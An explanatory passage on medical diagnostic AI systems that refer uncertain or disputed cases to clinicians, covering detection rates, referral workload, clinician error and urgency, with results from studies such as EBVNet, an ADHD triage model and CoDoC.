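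The gain sometimes came with more missed cancers. In the first collection, EBVNet alone detected 95 of the 98 virus-positive cancers. Combined with one of the senior pathologists, it detected only 86, though it also raised about 48 fewer false alarms. Human help also did little for the virus-positive slides that EBVNet missed, because all six pathologists had missed two of the three in the first collection and three of the five in the second.

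*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* instead sets the weights by seniority, giving the model 0.7 when it works with a junior doctor and 0.5 with a senior one. Senior doctors were 96.8% accurate alone and 98.1% accurate with the model. Fixed weights are easier to explain than EBVNet's formula, but they don't change when a junior doctor is sure about an obvious case.

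### Workload, fallible clinicians and delay

Referral adds work for clinicians who may already be overloaded. The ADHD system sent 61% of patients to a senior specialist. Tachmazidis and colleagues argue that referring even half of patients would speed up the service, because specialists previously assessed everyone. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because both models need scores from the DIVA interview, which only specially trained senior clinicians can conduct. Without DIVA, the tree's accuracy in cross-validation fell from 75% to 62%.

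The workload can also jump when a system moves to a new hospital. In KG-DG's worst test, on the APTOS photographs, the two models' accuracies were 24 points apart, so they must have disagreed on at least 24% of them. An agreement rule would have sent at least about 880 of the 3,662 photographs to a clinician. That would be a burden, but also a useful warning, because a hospital can count disputed cases from the first day, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The higher-confidence rule settles these cases without anyone noticing the disagreement.

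A clinic with limited staff can cap the share of patients it refers. It would then rank the disputed cases by how much a clinician's opinion is likely to help, refer those at the top, and use the more accurate model's diagnosis for the rest.

A second objection is that clinicians make mistakes too, perhaps most often on the cases that are difficult for the software. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared experts' diagnoses with those of a language model in 200 cases. The experts were right in 148 of the 158 cases where they agreed with the model, but in only 14 of the 42 where they disagreed. The model was not necessarily right in the other 28. These disagreements were between a person and a model, so the figures may not apply to disputes between two models, but they are a reason to doubt the 90% accuracy assumed for the invented clinic.

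Learning to defer partly answers this objection, because it refers a patient only if the clinician is likely to do better. But it can't detect when a particular reader is tired. Its estimates are based on how clinicians performed when the developers collected the data, and a radiologist at the end of a long shift may do worse. CoDoC improved on the results of every individual UK reader in the test, including readers whose opinions were not in its training data, so it doesn't seem to need data on the individual reader. Dvijotham and colleagues did not report results by time of day or length of shift.

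A patient with a disputed retinal photograph can usually wait a few days for a specialist, but one with a suspected collapsed lung can't. Developers can account for this by including the harm of waiting in the referral cost *c*, which makes *c* higher for urgent conditions. The software can also recommend the action with the lowest expected cost while the patient waits for a clinician, so that a referral doesn't leave the patient untreated.

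Average waits for an ADHD assessment in the UK have reached up to three years. If the 2023 system had been making the decisions, 193 of the 501 patients could have skipped the wait for a senior specialist, but 32 of those 193 would have received the wrong diagnosis.
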